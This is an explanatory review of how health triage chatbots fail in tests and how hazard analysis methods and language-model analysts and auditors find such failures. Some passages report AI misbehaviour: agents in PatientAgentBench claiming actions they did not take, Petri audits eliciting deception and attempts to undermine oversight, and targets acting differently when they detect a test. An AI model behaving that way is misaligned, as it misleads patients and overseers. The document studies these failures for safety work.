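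ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a suicide helpline below its reply. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results but in none of the 16 with normal results, although the patient was equally at risk.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then wrote five more cases, for a total of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in only four of them, and never in the 160 responses to the other ten. It appeared in 23 of 32 responses to a patient who had not thought of a method, but in only one of the six vignettes where the patient had thought of one. The researchers found no consistent relationship between the banner and either severity or laboratory results, so the first pair of vignettes had suggested too simple an explanation.

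A developer who tested the banner with a few short messages could easily have seen it work every time. Showing the banner when someone describes suicidal thoughts was presumably a stated requirement. The unstated requirement was that irrelevant facts in the same message must not affect whether it appears.

### What reviewers and OpenAI objected to

The peer reviewers had several objections besides the small number of emergencies. One pointed out that clinicians had written the vignettes and nobody had checked whether real users write like that. The same reviewer thought people with a true emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance than to ask a chatbot. Another noted that most of the 16 variations hardly changed the answers, so the researchers hadn't stress-tested the model 960 times. This last objection is convincing, and it means the 64 emergency responses contain much less information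 than responses to 64 different patients would.

Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their vignettes were complete and well organised, so their error rates are probably a lower bound for real use. But in a real conversation, the user leaves out some of the facts and the assistant can ask for them, so the error rate could be higher or lower.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access so far. This is a fair objection to the 51.6% figure, but it doesn't show that the product does better in longer conversations, and many people will send one message and act on the reply.

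### How much depends on asking for a letter

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this objection. The original prompts required a letter from A to D and told ChatGPT Health to choose one even if it would normally ask a question first. In a first experiment, the researchers gave five models a new asthma case, 25 times requiring a letter and 25 times letting the model answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

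This suggested that the letters had caused the failures, but a second experiment gave evidence against that. The researchers ran six models on the original 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, gender and so on. They also had a language model rewrite each vignette in words a patient might use, keeping the facts the same, and a physician checked the rewrites.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
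|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style | Own words | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

All the free-text answers scored as under-triage had advised same-day care. The four-level scale has no level for that between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the judge models that scored the answers put them in the less urgent category. Whether same-day care is soon enough for this asthma attack is a clinical question that the scale does not resolve. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care also depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report, and a single-message test ends before the patient can do so.

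Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region, so they haven't shown that its failures were artefacts. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the same four unvaried vignettes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results still show that a developer should score the kind of answer patients will get and decide beforehand how to classify "get seen today".

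### Psychiatric emergencies and missing danger signs

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) was a larger single-message test that covered mental health. It used 112 vignettes, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. A language model turned each vignette into a message from the patient or someone else, such as a relative. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), with a wide confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. In the other 763 errors, they rated the case as too urgent, over-triaging about 61% of non-emergencies.

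The 5.5% and 51.6% figures come from studies of different products and different cases, and one asthma case accounts for most of the higher figure, so the difference doesn't mean that psychiatric triage is easier. The "correct" answers were also debatable. When 50 clinicians rated the psychiatric vignettes, pairs agreed 63.1% of the time on average, and at least three-quarters of the ratings matched for only 62 of the 112 vignettes.

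The explanations for the 23 missed emergencies resemble the one in the asthma case because, in both studies, a chatbot treated the absence of a well-known danger sign as evidence of safety. In the missed emergencies, the chatbots often recognised that a person was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect themselves, but advised waiting a day or two because the person had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent. They reported high confidence in all 23 cases, so asking them how sure they were would not have helped.

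These messages were also unlike most of what people type. Their median length was 564 words, and each contained every fact needed for the right decision, whereas a person in crisis might send one line.

Averages can also hide where the errors fall. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two triage tools on 10,030 hospital cases, one using a prompted language model and the other adding fixed rules. The first under-triaged 13.1% of all cases but 67.1% of those at the most urgent level. The second under-triaged 29.8% and 85.1%. When the first tool under-triaged the most urgent patients, it was nearly always by a single level, so a nurse would still have given those patients high priority. The tool with rules did worse even though it was more consistent, giving the same urgency level every time in a test that repeated 40 cases 20 times each.

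### Advice that comes before the question

In a single-message test, the assistant gets all its facts at once. Staged disclosure can show whether it waits for the facts it needs. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) splits 500 cases, rebuilt from sources such as medical dialogues and online consultations, into 1,059 stages. At each stage, a model sees everything the patient has said so far and writes a reply. Depending on the stage, the right action is to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care.

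The researchers tested 11 models on 269 held-out stages and scored the models by macro-F1, which averages performance over the four actions and has a maximum of 100. With no instructions, the models scored between 31.2 and 50.4. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented improved ten of the 11 and raised the range to 46.9–63.4. Even then, only 33.5% of replies asked for more information when that was the right action. Most of the others recommended some kind of care too early.

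In an example from Hua and colleagues, a user writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" to ChatGPT. The reply starts with advice to lie down and drink water, then lists more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, describes common causes and ends with four questions. All of this may be correct, but a dizzy person has to read to the end to find the questions she needs to answer.

The benchmark may be too strict about such replies. Each reply gets a single label, so the labelling model has to choose which part of a mixed reply to count. A reply that lists warning signs and then asks a question may score badly but in some cases be safer than one that only asks, because the list could protect someone who never answers. GPT-5.5 also drafted the cases and labelled the replies. A doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee reviewed the cases that needed human judgement, and a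 practising triage nurse might have judged them differently.

### Later facts that make the decision worse

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how models use facts that arrive later in a conversation. They used 425 nurse-patient conversations that language models generated from hospital cases and 50 that clinicians wrote. Six models assigned one of five urgency levels after the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, and again at four later points. The researchers measured agreement with the correct level using a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large errors more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

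The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete hospital record at once. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and receiving more of the conversation didn't significantly help. The best model scored 0.295 on a sample of 50 conversations where the models could choose when to decide. Three expert clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on the same 50, so the conversations contained the necessary facts. The clinicians also tended to wait longer before deciding. The clinicians' scores are remarkably high for triage, and a conversation that a language model writes from a case of known urgency may be easier to classify than a real one.

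The researchers then altered the conversations to see which parts mattered. Deleting the first four turns changed the results throughout, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. They describe this as anchoring on the main complaint, which suggests that models rely most on whatever comes first. However, the models seem to rely heavily on the complaint wherever it appears, since performance recovered fully when those four turns were moved to the end and the models had read them. Order probably has some effect too, since shuffling the turns changed the results for every model.

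Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could both pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked, so the models had not simply overlooked the later facts. Yet in the four models where the researchers could measure it, the typical probability assigned to the correct level fell over the conversation to between a half and a sixth of its starting value. (Average surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability, rose by 0.74 to 1.82.) Letting the models reason at length before answering didn't solve the problem.

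This is the closest any of these studies comes to the case of the woman on warfarin. An assistant might correctly list "takes warfarin" in its summary and still not change its decision.

### Symptoms inside an administrative request

Neither of the staged tests lets the assistant take actions. In *PATIENTAGENTBENCH*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon (2026) gave ten models 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and renewing prescriptions, and had them talk to simulated patients with detailed health records. Each model went through the same 1,200 scenarios. A panel of judge models scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including triage, safety and whether the agent used its tools correctly.

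Pass rates varied most on triage, from 32% for the weakest model to 88% for the strongest. Agents often carried out an administrative request without checking whether the patient had a clinical problem. In an invented example, a man asks to move Thursday's blood-pressure check to next week because he gets too breathless to climb the stairs to the clinic. An agent that only rebooks the check has done what he asked, but it has also delayed his only appointment when new breathlessness may need urgent assessment.

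A vignette ends with a question about urgency, which prompts the model to do triage. The man asks about a date, so the agent has to detect the need for triage without that prompt.

The weakest models also claimed to have done things they had not. The strongest failed on safety in only 1–3% of cases, for example by relying on unverified tool results or leaving out crisis resources in an emergency. Vatanparvar and colleagues report 79–93% "adjacent" agreement between the judge models and clinicians, which presumably means scores within one point of each other. On a five-point scale, two people scoring at random would agree that closely 52% of the time, so the judges are useful but less precise than the percentages make them seem.

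### What real people left out and overlooked

The last step replaces the simulated patient with a person. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

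People using a language model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. Yet the models did much better when the researchers gave them the whole scenario directly.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action when given the whole scenario |
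|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

With each of the three models, fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right action. The table shows that the rate of identifying relevant conditions fell, on average, by about 26 percentage points before the model had named one, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer.

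Part of the first loss came from participants leaving out important facts. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only some of these facts, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some of the loss may also have come from a difference in the task. The researchers asked the models directly for conditions, while a participant might ask only whether a headache could be due to stress.

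The second loss happened after the model had given the right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did barely better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions. A longer list is more likely to include the right condition, but it leaves the hard task of picking it out to the user, who is the least equipped to do it.

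The models could also give inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants. These simulated participants chose the right action in 57.3% of conversations, well above the human rate. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated participants were right or all ten were wrong, whereas people varied much more. The simulated results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard to triage, and did not predict which conditions people would miss. This is a serious problem for developers who rely on simulated patients alone. More elaborate simulated patients, such as those in PatientAgentBench,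 may be more realistic, but someone has to compare them with real people to find out.

The trial was limited because its participants weren't ill or frightened and had an accurate written description of their symptoms. It also took place in 2024 with models that companies have since replaced. An OpenAI spokesperson told OPB (2026) that an earlier study, apparently this one, used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. Newer models may ask better questions and give shorter lists. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests would help real users or only widen the gap.

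### Whether an analysis could have named these failures first

The table below matches each failure with a guideword or an STPA question. The matches were made with the results already known, so they show only that each failure fits one of the methods' prompts, not that a team using them would have thought of it.

| Failure | Prompt that fits | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| An asthma attack gets a doctor's visit within two days | STPA: action not given | The assistant does not advise emergency care when breathing is getting worse but the patient can still speak in full sentences |
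| The crisis banner disappears | "As well as", applied to the patient's message | The message also contains normal laboratory results, and no banner appears |
| Advice comes before the necessary question | "Before", applied to the advice | The assistant recommends a level of care before it has the facts to choose one |
| Later facts don't improve the decision | "Late", applied to the patient's history | A fact arrives after the main complaint and has no effect, or the wrong one |
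| The agent books an appointment without checking symptoms | STPA: action given when it is unsafe | The assistant postpones an appointment when the patient has new breathlessness |
| A participant leaves out a symptom | "Part of", applied to the patient's description | The assistant gets the headache but not how suddenly it began |
| A participant doesn't use a correct suggestion | STPA: action has no effect | The assistant names the right condition among others, and the patient picks a different one |

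A team could have written some of these entries without any special insight, since most clinicians would say early in a workshop that patients leave things out and ignore advice. But they couldn't have said how large the problem was. Before the trial, a group might well have rated the likelihood of someone reading the right answer and not using it as "low".

The asthma entry is harder to think of without hindsight. Analysts using STPA ask when it would be unsafe not to advise emergency care. The obvious answer is "when the patient can't breathe", but ChatGPT Health handled that kind of textbook emergency well. Someone has to suggest the patient who is getting worse but can still talk. A respiratory nurse probably would if the analysts asked her which patients had been sicker than they looked.

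An analyst would need luck to come up with the entry about laboratory results. The guideword "as well as" prompts an analyst to add something to the message, but there are endless things to add, and few people would guess that normal blood tests could stop the suicide helpline banner from appearing. It would be more practical here to turn the guideword into an automatic test that adds many kinds of irrelevant detail to the same message and checks that the banner still appears.

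The two haemorrhage messages fit the table least well. An analyst could enter "the assistant gives the wrong advice" under "value", but the entry would describe one message at a time and wouldn't prompt the team to send the same symptoms in slightly different words and compare the replies.

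## Language models as hazard analysts and as testers

A language model can write the many message variations a team would need to catch a failure like the disappearing crisis banner. Developers use such models as hazard analysts and as testers. A hazard analyst model reads a description of a system and proposes what could go wrong, so it can start before anyone has built the system. A tester model exchanges messages with the working system to look for failures. In the warfarin case, an analyst model might write "the patient mentions a blood thinner after the assistant has given its advice". A tester model would play that patient and record the reply.

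### Early experiments with ChatGPT

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) described a simple water heater to ChatGPT and asked it 78 questions based on STPA's prompts, such as whether switching the heater on too early could make the water dangerously hot. They classified every word of the answers. 64% of the answers contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained an error. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest version of the heater to 36% for the most complex.

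The experiment tested whether ChatGPT could assess hazards that the researchers had already named. In preliminary runs it had also suggested other hazards, such as the tank freezing, so the researchers added a sentence telling it that there were no more dangerous events. Someone looking for missing requirements would have wanted those suggestions.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares ChatGPT's results with two published STPA analyses by experts, one of emergency braking in cars and one of electricity demand management. When the researchers accepted its first answer, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some of the experts'. It found all of the experts' and more when they took it through the method step by step, and did best when experts examined each answer before asking the next question. However, no expert team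 spent the same time working without ChatGPT, so the comparison doesn't show how much the model contributed. The published analyses may also have been in ChatGPT's training data.

A prompt that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action gave a proportion of correct answers about 6 percentage points higher than a general prompt did, but on average it gave 1.5 fewer correct answers per control action. A team looking for gaps should probably prefer the general prompt, because reviewers can delete wrong answers but can't check ones the model left out.

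### More hazards than anyone can check

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* used GPT-4o to analyse an assistant that recommends hiking trails. The analysis identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Working through the losses took the model a few minutes and cost less than $2. With human supervision, the model then merged the hazards into 50.

The researchers say they would not have anticipated many of these hazards. One example they give is that the assistant "recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". This entry covers both a trampled nesting site and a walker caught in a storm, which need different remedies. A team working from the merged list could address one and mark the whole entry as resolved.

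GPT-4o also suggested 10 to 15 controls for each hazard, and the researchers developed controls for three of the 50 hazards. One control was a dashboard for monitoring the assistant. When they applied STPA's questions to it, they realised that nothing ensured anyone would look at the dashboard, so they added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms and monthly check-ins with the operator. A triage service that sends flagged conversations to a reviewer could easily have the same gap. No expert analysed the trail assistant separately, so nobody knows which hazards are missing from the 1,159.

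Many entries in such lists may also be wrong. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* compared worksheets from four models with a reference. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19–37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet, of which about 7 to 13 would be valid at those rates. The models had probably learned what a HAZOP worksheet looks like better than how the process works. The safeguards they proposed also relied heavily on procedures, which work only if people follow them.

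Better prompts help up to a point. The Chemical Engineer's *AI’s Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes a tool whose results improved greatly over a week of refining its instructions. It still produced some failure modes that weren't credible and some conclusions that the information provided couldn't support. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, combined several prompting techniques, including worked examples, to analyse a portable water-production system. They had system experts review the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness, and present the model as an aid to the early stages of a HAZOP. Missing failure modes are harder for expert reviewers to catch than invented ones, because reviewers have to think of them unprompted.

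### A CT scan without a porter

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) maps the functions that make up everyday work and how variation in one affects the others. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton asked Google Bard, a chatbot that Google has since replaced, to map the path of a patient who needs an emergency CT scan in England. Bard listed eight functions, from requesting the scan to reporting the result, but left out moving the patient from the emergency department to the scanner.

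The gap was obvious to one of the researchers, who knew this pathway. When told about it, Bard added three functions: requesting a transfer, assigning a porter and moving the patient. A current model might well include the porter from the start.

Bard's other weakness was in describing how each function could vary. It concentrated on errors, misunderstandings and staff who ignored protocols, and gave less attention to trade-offs, such as a radiologist having to choose between assessing new requests and clearing a backlog of reports. This weakness may last longer, since radiologists probably seldom write such trade-offs down and a model would have had little chance to learn them.

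The researchers also asked Bard to criticise its own work from the viewpoint of an experienced radiographer. This can improve a draft with little effort, but it adds no knowledge of the hospital beyond what the model already learned.

### A tool that applies STPA to itself

Software can prevent some omissions. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The language model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip a type of unsafe action. But the model still has to name the controllers, and the tool creates no slots for any it misses, such as a violent partner sitting beside the patient.

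The researchers also had the tool analyse its own design. They had already written 29 principles for such tools: 21 about the analysis, such as not inventing safety standards, and eight about the surrounding software, such as logging every call to the model. A program searched the tool's self-analysis for phrases that matched each principle. Two Claude models together matched 18 of the 21 analysis principles and all eight software principles. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together matched 12 of the 21 and three of the eight.

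The researchers conclude that a strong model can recover the principles from the tool's design. But all 29 were in the models' instructions during these runs, so the models could have copied them. Only the weaker pair of models was tested without the instructions. They matched an average of 4.7 of the eight over three runs, compared with 3.0 with the instructions, which suggests that the design does prompt some of the principles. The same instructions also produced almost none of the eight when the system was a car's brakes or an infusion pump.

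The counts are unreliable in other ways. Lengthening the description of the tool, without adding any components, raised the weaker pair's result from three of the eight to all eight. The fullest instructions had earlier produced a jump in coverage, but this did not happen when the researchers repeated the experiment. When another language model graded the same analyses, its grades agreed only moderately with those of the phrase-matching program (kappa 0.39). Practising safety engineers have not yet scored any of the analyses.

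In a separate test for invented content, the researchers wrote 20 requests meant to make the tool err, for example by citing a false standard or leaving out a type of unsafe action. Adding the 21 principles to the tool's instructions raised the share of fully safe results from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

### Reading the model's draft first

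In most of these workflows, a model drafts the analysis and an expert reviews it. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that this order can make the final analysis worse than one the expert would have produced alone. Reviewers may adopt the draft's categories, spend their time checking what it contains, and doubt any hazard it omits. Managers may also allow less time for the analysis because the draft took only minutes.

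Let *q*ₕ be the probability that an expert working alone finds a given hazard, *q*ₘ the probability that the model finds it, and *s* the share of the expert's ability that survives these effects. If the expert keeps everything the model found correctly, the expected share of hazards found is

*Q* = *q*ₘ + (1 − *q*ₘ)*sq*ₕ.

Siddique assumes that *q*ₕ is 0.85, *q*ₘ is 0.65 and *s* is about 0.1, which gives 68%, compared with 85% for the expert working alone. The result depends heavily on *s*. With the other two values fixed, matching the 85% would require the expert to keep about 67% of their ability to find what the draft missed.

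According to Siddique, nobody has measured *s* for hazard analysis. Siddique cites related evidence from a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks that were beyond the AI's abilities. Siddique proposes that experts write their own list of hazards before they see the model's, then ask the model what they missed. This takes so little effort that it is worth doing even if the effect is much smaller than Siddique assumes.

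### How an automated auditor works

A tester model has to do more than write a list. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool in which AI agents test other models. It uses three models: an auditor, a target (the model under test) and a judge. An audit runs as follows:

1. The auditor receives a seed instruction that says what kind of behaviour to look for.
2. The auditor invents a scenario and simulates everything around the target, including the user's messages and the results of any tools.
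3. The auditor chooses each message in the light of the target's last reply. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.
4. The judge scores the transcript.

Seeds leave much of the detail open. Those in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tell the auditor to invent a new scenario instead of reusing a known template. The judge then gives a score from 1 to 10 for the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation, so a good final reply can't cancel out an earlier dangerous one.

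MATRIX's simulated patients act out a type of input that someone has specified, whereas Petri's auditor can change course when an approach isn't working. Suppose a triage team writes the seed "Play a patient who mentions an important medicine only after getting advice". The auditor could choose warfarin and a bumped head in one audit, and insulin and vomiting in the next. If the assistant reacted correctly to "warfarin", the auditor could go back one message and use a brand name. The seed is the guideword "late" applied to the patient's medicines, so a table of deviations can supply many of the seeds.

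The original release tested 14 models with 111 seeds and elicited behaviours such as deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. A health service would need to write its own seeds and scoring rules, because a judge that scores deception could easily pass an honest assistant that overlooks warfarin.

### What the scores can show

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) independently checked Petri 2.0 by comparing ordinary models with copies altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. The researchers used one model as both auditor and judge and ran each test ten times. In the set-ups they considered reliable, the altered copy scored worse on Petri's measure of "concerning" behaviour more than 99% of the time. The score can therefore detect a large, deliberate change, but this test provides little evidence about whether a judge would catch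 a much smaller failure, such as forgetting one drug in one conversation.

The same paper cites a finding by Petri's developers that a model's absolute score depends on the mix of seeds, so comparisons between models are more informative. A triage team could make its assistant's average score worse by adding harder seeds. It could use the same seeds to compare two versions of the assistant, but not to estimate how many patients will get bad advice. Petri's developers also found that a weak auditor finds fewer problems, so a good score may reflect the auditor's limits.

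The target may also behave differently if it detects a test. Petri 2.0 includes measures to make its scenarios more realistic, and *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tests others. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gives auditors transcripts to draw on, and warns that the context an auditor receives can affect what it elicits. Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment". For triage, the obvious way to add realism would be to use transcripts from real patients, with their consent and with identifying details removed.

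### When one model has every role

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. A triage team could go further and have one model propose the hazards, play the patient and grade the replies. If that model doesn't connect warfarin with head injuries, it may never write the scenario, never mention the drug when playing the patient, and fail to flag an unsafe reply if the subject comes up anyway.

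Suppose an assistant can fail in 100 ways, the model overlooks 20 of them when it proposes hazards, and all 20 happen by chance in conversations about something else. A judge that misses a fifth of failures, for reasons unrelated to the first model's, would flag 16 of the 20, but a judge that misses the same failures as the first model would flag none, however many conversations the team ran.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* roughly measures such overlap, although its researchers don't present it that way. They gave four models identical instructions to analyse the tool's design, and counted how many of the 21 principles about the analysis each model matched.

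| Model | Principles matched, out of 21 | Unsafe control actions listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 248 |
| All four combined | 17 | Not calculated |

The other three models also missed all four of the principles that Claude Sonnet 4 missed. If each model's misses had fallen at random, the expected number of principles missed by all four models would be about 0.3 (21 × 12/21 × 9/21 × 6/21 × 4/21). The models may share blind spots, those four principles may have been hard for any analyst to apply to this tool, or the phrase-matching program may have failed to recognise them. A human expert's analysis of the same tool would help to distinguish between these explanations. Still, the result suggests that adding models from other companies may widen a search less than a team would hope.

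Siddique's equations include a term for hazards that every analyst misses. With the values chosen for it, three human experts and a model working separately still miss 12% of hazards. Almost all of that comes from the shared term, so a fourth or fifth expert with the same background would hardly reduce it. But the equation shouldn't be used for planning, because it puts the share of hazards found by one expert and the model at 84%, slightly below the 85% for the expert alone. That is impossible if the team keeps everything either finds.

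Human review can catch failures that the model misses, provided people see more than the model's selection. In *AuditBench* (2026), which evaluates auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, Petri produced about 318 transcripts per model, and a judge's scores for "concerning" and "bizarre" behaviour determined which 50 went to the investigating agent. If a triage team chose transcripts for its clinicians this way, they would never see a calm, friendly conversation that left a patient in danger but received low scores from the judge. The team could also give the clinicians a random sample of the remaining transcripts, though they would still have to notice any failures in it. If 2% of the remaining transcripts contained a failure, a sample of 50 would have a 64% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance.

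Incident reports are useful because they record failures that happened, whether or not a model would have predicted them. A team could collect incidents from after the model's training ended, give the model a description of the service as it was before them, and count how many of those failures it proposes. Shebl and colleagues made a similar comparison between hospital teams' FMEA results and incident reports. Siddique points out that companies seldom share such records because of liability and intellectual property. A new triage assistant has no incidents of its own, so its developers might have to start with those from the nurses' telephone line it is replacing.

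## How complete a list of hazards can be

Suppose that a triage team has applied SHARD's five guidewords to 40 flows of information and filled in all 200 rows of its worksheet. The team leader tells the hospital that the hazard analysis is complete. She could mean that:

- the team applied every guideword to every flow
- the list contains every hazard that people already knew about
- the assistant has no other hazards

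Anyone can check whether the team applied every guideword by looking for empty rows. Checking whether the list includes every known hazard means comparing it with other sources, such as another team's list or a hospital's incident reports, and there is always another source to compare. Nobody can check directly that no hazards remain, because that would require a complete list of the real hazards, and the team is doing the analysis because it doesn't have one.

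A thorough procedure can still miss hazards. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) describe an STPA of a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they don't react. They are confident in the results, which they call an almost complete set of potential hazards, because the analyst checked every component in the diagram against STPA's prompts. But a colleague who applied FMEA to the same system found eight hazards that the STPA had missed.

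Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA's four types of unsafe action are "provably complete". This claim is also about the questions, and each question can have any number of answers. Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, worked through STPA's questions for 119 control actions and listed 496 unsafe ones. The work was thorough, but the numbers aren't enough to tell whether the physicists thought of every answer.

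### Two workshops at a warfarin clinic

If a method found every important hazard, two good methods should produce similar lists. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tested this at a London service where pharmacists look after patients who take warfarin. They compared two methods:

- In the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a facilitator goes through the steps of a process and asks questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?"
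- In healthcare FMEA, a version of FMEA for hospitals, participants list how each step could fail. Here they also rated each failure's severity and likelihood, which gave it a colour from green to red.

Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and nobody attended both. The workshops took place on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks. Two researchers then compared the lists.

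| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

More than half of each list had no counterpart in the other. Of the risks the FMEA group wanted to analyse further, it gave 12 the highest rating, red. None of the 12 fully matched a SWIFT risk, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all.

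Both groups also missed problems the service already knew about. Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with other services, especially GPs, as a key problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinics take blood samples. They also didn't mention that the electronic record might differ from the paper record the patient carries.

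Potts and colleagues blame much of this on the diagram, which covered only work that the service directly controlled. The format also contributed. The FMEA group began to discuss whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the process. Its final list had only a narrower entry, about patients not understanding a new dose. The woman in the constructed case didn't know that her evening tablet was a blood thinner, which is the kind of problem the group stopped discussing.

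Nine of the ten participants said their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. Like the people interviewed about Hinata, they were much better at judging hazards already identified than at noticing missing ones.

### Whether the method or the team makes the difference

The two London workshops differed in method, length and participants, so the results can't show which difference caused the mismatch. The two hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied, by contrast, both used ordinary FMEA on the same two antibiotics. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) reports that each team listed about 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams' lists of the five most important failures did not overlap. One team's risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518.

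The 17 shared failures are about 20% of the 83 that the teams found in total. In the London workshops, the overlap was about 21%, counting partial matches as half. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the services were different and different researchers did the matching. Still, it suggests that who takes part matters at least as much as which method they use.

The two antibiotic teams diverged when they had to think of what could go wrong at each step of the process. They hadn't misunderstood the process itself, since both drew the same main steps as a researcher who spent two weeks shadowing pharmacists on the wards.

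Reports that a new method finds extra hazards need some caution for the same reason. In a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari notes that STPA has found faults in some systems that traditional methods had missed. But in Sulaman and colleagues' comparison of FMEA and STPA, each method found hazards the other did not. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA 22, for a total of 30 different hazards. The text gives nine as unique to STPA, but the detailed table shows 11, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two of FMEA's. Only one person applied each method, so the differences could come from the people rather than the methods.

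Neither analysis of the braking system found a hazard caused by human error. The researchers suggest this is because the system involves little human input. But a driver might come to rely on the automatic brakes, or ignore a real warning after several false ones. Omitting these errors from both analyses doesn't make them less likely.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) partly separated the effects of the method from those of the people using it. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, applying each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system.

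| Method | "Recall" | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.231 | 30% | 88 minutes |

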